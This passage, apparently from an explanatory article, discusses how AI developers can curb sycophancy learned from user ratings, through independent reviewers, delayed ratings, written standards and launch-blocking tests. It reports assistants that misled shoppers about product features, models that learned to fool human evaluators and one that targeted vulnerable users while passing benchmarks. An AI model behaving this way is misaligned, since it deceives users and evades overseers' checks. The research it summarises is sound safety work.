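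Discarding all user ratings would waste useful information. OpenAI maintains that a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong", and the BlenderBot 3x data supports this, since crowdworkers were far less likely to approve of messages that users had marked as faulty. But a thumbs-down for a missing date looks the same as one for unwelcome advice. A developer could use the ratings to find answers worth checking, then have someone other than the user decide what, if anything, was wrong. That reviewer would add the missing date and keep the candid advice about the furious letter.

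### Asking for the rating later

People might rate advice more accurately after seeing how it worked out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a shopping assistant. One version of a small Llama model was trained on ratings given straight after each conversation, and another on ratings given after a simulated outcome, such as learning that a television lacked the required resolution. A larger model played the customer during training. Then 200 people used the two assistants to make simulated purchases.

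| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

Right after the chat, people were about equally happy with both assistants. Only the outcome showed that one had misled them, in some cases by claiming that products had features they lacked. The method works because exaggeration can raise a customer's hopes but cannot change what the product does. Training used simulated outcomes, so the developer did not have to wait for real purchases.

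Shopping suits this method because the customer soon finds out whether the product meets a stated requirement. Advice about a marriage may take years to prove right or wrong, and a simulation of the result would be largely guesswork. Later ratings also depend on people recognizing the harm. Most of the Claude users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them said they still believed them and didn't express regret, so asking them again might have produced another positive rating.

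### Reviewers with written standards

A reviewer who did not write the letter has less reason to want praise for it. Written standards can also require reviewers to mark down flattery, as OpenAI's contractors already do. There is some evidence that a broader standard helps. Sharma, McCain and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used it to choose among 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite potentially disempowering replies. Choosing the highest-scoring answer did not substantially change how often such replies appeared, so the model did not show the strong preference for them that raw thumbs data might suggest, nor did it reliably discourage them.

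Models can learn to fool reviewers too. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues (2024) in which models learned to convince human evaluators that wrong answers were right. But the assistant normally knows nothing about independent reviewers, so it cannot adapt its flattery to one person's weaknesses, as it can with users. It can learn only tricks that work on reviewers in general, and written standards and regular checks are more likely to catch those.

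### Tests that can stop a launch

A test for sycophancy helps only if a bad result can delay the release, and OpenAI has promised that it can. The test also has to cover several kinds of behavior. In Naveed and Fain's study, the mildly and strongly flattering versions both affirmed users' feelings in about 94% of answers, so a test of warm language alone would have rated them the same. But the strongly flattering version was much more likely to side with both people in a quarrel.

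Developers can do some of this testing before they train the assistant. They can give the reward model pairs of answers, one that agrees with a user's mistake and one that corrects it, and see which scores higher. Checking the highest scores as well as the averages would catch cases like the one charming answer in ten.

Developers need to test the finished assistant with memory switched on and with different kinds of user, because the model that targeted the vulnerable 2% of users looked normal on general benchmarks. If 1,000 test conversations had the same mix of users as that experiment, about 20 would involve a vulnerable user. If the model encouraged harm in all 20, the overall rate would be 2%, which a developer could easily mistake for noise. The rate for vulnerable users, measured separately, would be 100%.
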